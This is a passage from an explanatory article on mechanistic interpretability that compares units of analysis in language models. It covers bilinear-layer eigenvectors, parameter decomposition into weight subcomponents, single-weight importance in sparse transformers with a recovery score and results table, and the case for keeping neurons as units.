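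The decomposition requires no data when the outputs have known meanings, as digits do. For a language model, Pearce and colleagues took the input and output features from sparse autoencoders, which are trained on activations. They found a small circuit that reverses the sentiment of the predicted word after "not". They could also approximate many output features well with a few eigenvectors each.

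Using bilinear layers instead of SwiGLU layers seems to reduce performance only slightly. Pearce and colleagues report that bilinear layers reach the same loss when trained for the same time, and a slightly higher loss when trained on the same amount of data. The greater drawback is that the calculation can't explain an existing Llama or OLMo model, because their gates are nonlinear.

### Splitting whole weight matrices

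Parameter decomposition analyzes an existing model using units that need not coincide with neurons. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) decomposes each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one matrices called subcomponents, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. In the matrix that feeds an MLP, a subcomponent can therefore read a feature from the residual stream and pass it to many neurons, and a single neuron can receive input from many subcomponents. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

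Any matrix has infinitely many decompositions of this kind, so the method adds several requirements. The parts must add up to the original weights, and each should be simple. As few parts as possible should matter on any one input. Finally, it must be safe to remove any combination of the parts that don't matter on that input.

The last requirement guards against parts that look unnecessary only because they cancel each other. If two parts cancel exactly, removing both changes nothing, but removing one does damage. An earlier version of the method removed random combinations of parts and might rarely have picked a harmful one. The new version, called adversarial parameter decomposition, searches during training for the combination whose removal does the most damage.

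The method requires running the model on text throughout, so its units are made of weights but are not derived from the weights alone. Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile. They report that most subcomponents were highly interpretable, and that the subcomponents reproduced the model's behaviour with fewer active units than transcoders did. The subcomponents were also less prone to feature splitting, in which one feature splits into several narrower ones.

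In attention layers, subcomponents typically spanned several heads, so individual heads did not match the functions found. Bushnaq and colleagues also changed the model's predictions about emotions by editing its parameters by hand, which is a harder test than describing a unit. But the model is tiny by current standards, and they call the edit a proof of concept.

### When a single weight matters

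Weight analysis can also examine a single entry of a neuron's weight vector. In an ordinary transformer, a single entry means little because the residual stream has no preferred axes. Sparse training makes nearly all weights zero, and rotating the stream would make many of those zeros nonzero, so the stream's individual coordinates can acquire their own meanings.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied which inputs a single MLP weight matters for. They set the weight to zero, ran the model on text and recorded where its predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each intended to pick out those positions. In a code model, for example, one weight mattered at the words "import" and "from".

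To score a function, they left the weight at zero except at the positions the function picked out. Let L₀ be the loss of the intact model, L_zero the loss with the weight at zero everywhere, and L_f the loss with the weight restored only at the chosen positions. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_f − L₀)/(L_zero − L₀)

They repeated the calculation with the weight restored only at the other positions, and called the result the inverse. A weight counted as interpretable if recovery was at least 0.75, the inverse was at most 0.25 and the function picked out no more than half of all positions. For example, if zeroing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010 and restoring it at the chosen positions leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.00095, the inverse is 0.05, and the weight meets both thresholds.

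The study covered two sparse and two dense models. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights that passed. In the last column, passing required a reliably high average over ten further samples of text.

| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable over ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code model, about 99% zeros | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Children's story model, about 98% zeros | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
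| Children's story model, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison between the two story models is the most informative because they have the same architecture. Sparse training raised the reliable share about sixfold. The abstract gives a range of 12 to 31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns, so 15.0% and 9.6% are the safer figures. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the rates by up to 30 percentage points, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

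In the code model, one neuron activates mostly on numbers, so it looks like a simple digit detector. It has only nine nonzero input weights, and these matter on different kinds of number, such as those with one, two or three digits. A neuron that seems to have one function can therefore still have parts with distinct roles. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes. Their functions also use only nearby tokens, so they would miss a weight whose importance depends on meaning or on distant text.

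Sparse weights can also be obtained from a model that is already trained. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) replaces all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT2-small with sparse factors that have 26.8 million nonzero entries in total. After fine-tuning, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start on more than 100 times as much text. The units of analysis are then the connections between the factors, and fitting them requires data. Sparse models in general call for caution, because in a 2026 replication by Drori, cited in *Characterizing interference weights*, small, readable circuits did not reflect what the model actually did.

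### The case for keeping the neuron

All of these units except the neuron itself require something extra:

| Unit | Extra training or fitting | Text needed to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | none | none |
| ROTATE channel | a search for each weight vector | none, but descriptions used some |
| Eigenvector of a bilinear layer | a model with bilinear layers | none if the output directions are known |
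| Subcomponent of a weight matrix | a decomposition of the whole model | yes |
| Single weight in a sparse model | a model trained to be sparse | none, but explaining it takes text |

The architecture fixes which neurons exist, so two analysts of the same model will study the same neurons. Learned units can change with the training text, the number of units and the balance between competing goals, which λ sets in ROTATE. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim make a similar argument for using raw weights in sparse models. They point out that with a learned decomposition, it can be unclear whether the units reflect the model's computation or the objective used to find them.

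Neurons also have a real role in the computation, because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. A researcher can therefore switch off a neuron exactly, whereas a transcoder feature belongs to a substitute that only approximates the layer. The argument from the nonlinearity doesn't apply to bilinear layers, and a neuron may still have more than one meaning.

Some neurons are also interpretable as they are, including many of the universal neurons in GPT-2 and the concept neurons in Llama-2-7B. They are a minority, and results from Dravid and colleagues suggest that this minority shrinks as models grow. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that neurons, heads and layers don't reliably correspond to single computations.

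The two positions can be reconciled. Neurons are a useful index because each one has weights that are easy to measure and parts that can be examined further, but they are a poor list of the model's concepts. ROTATE already combines the two positions by treating each neuron as a container for several channels. A similar approach could improve the input-output cosine. Given a set of learned features, an analyst could compute (w_in · f)(w_out · f) for each neuron and feature, then count how many neurons with a cosine near zero have large terms of opposite sign. This would show how common such cancellation is in real models, although the result would depend on the features chosen.
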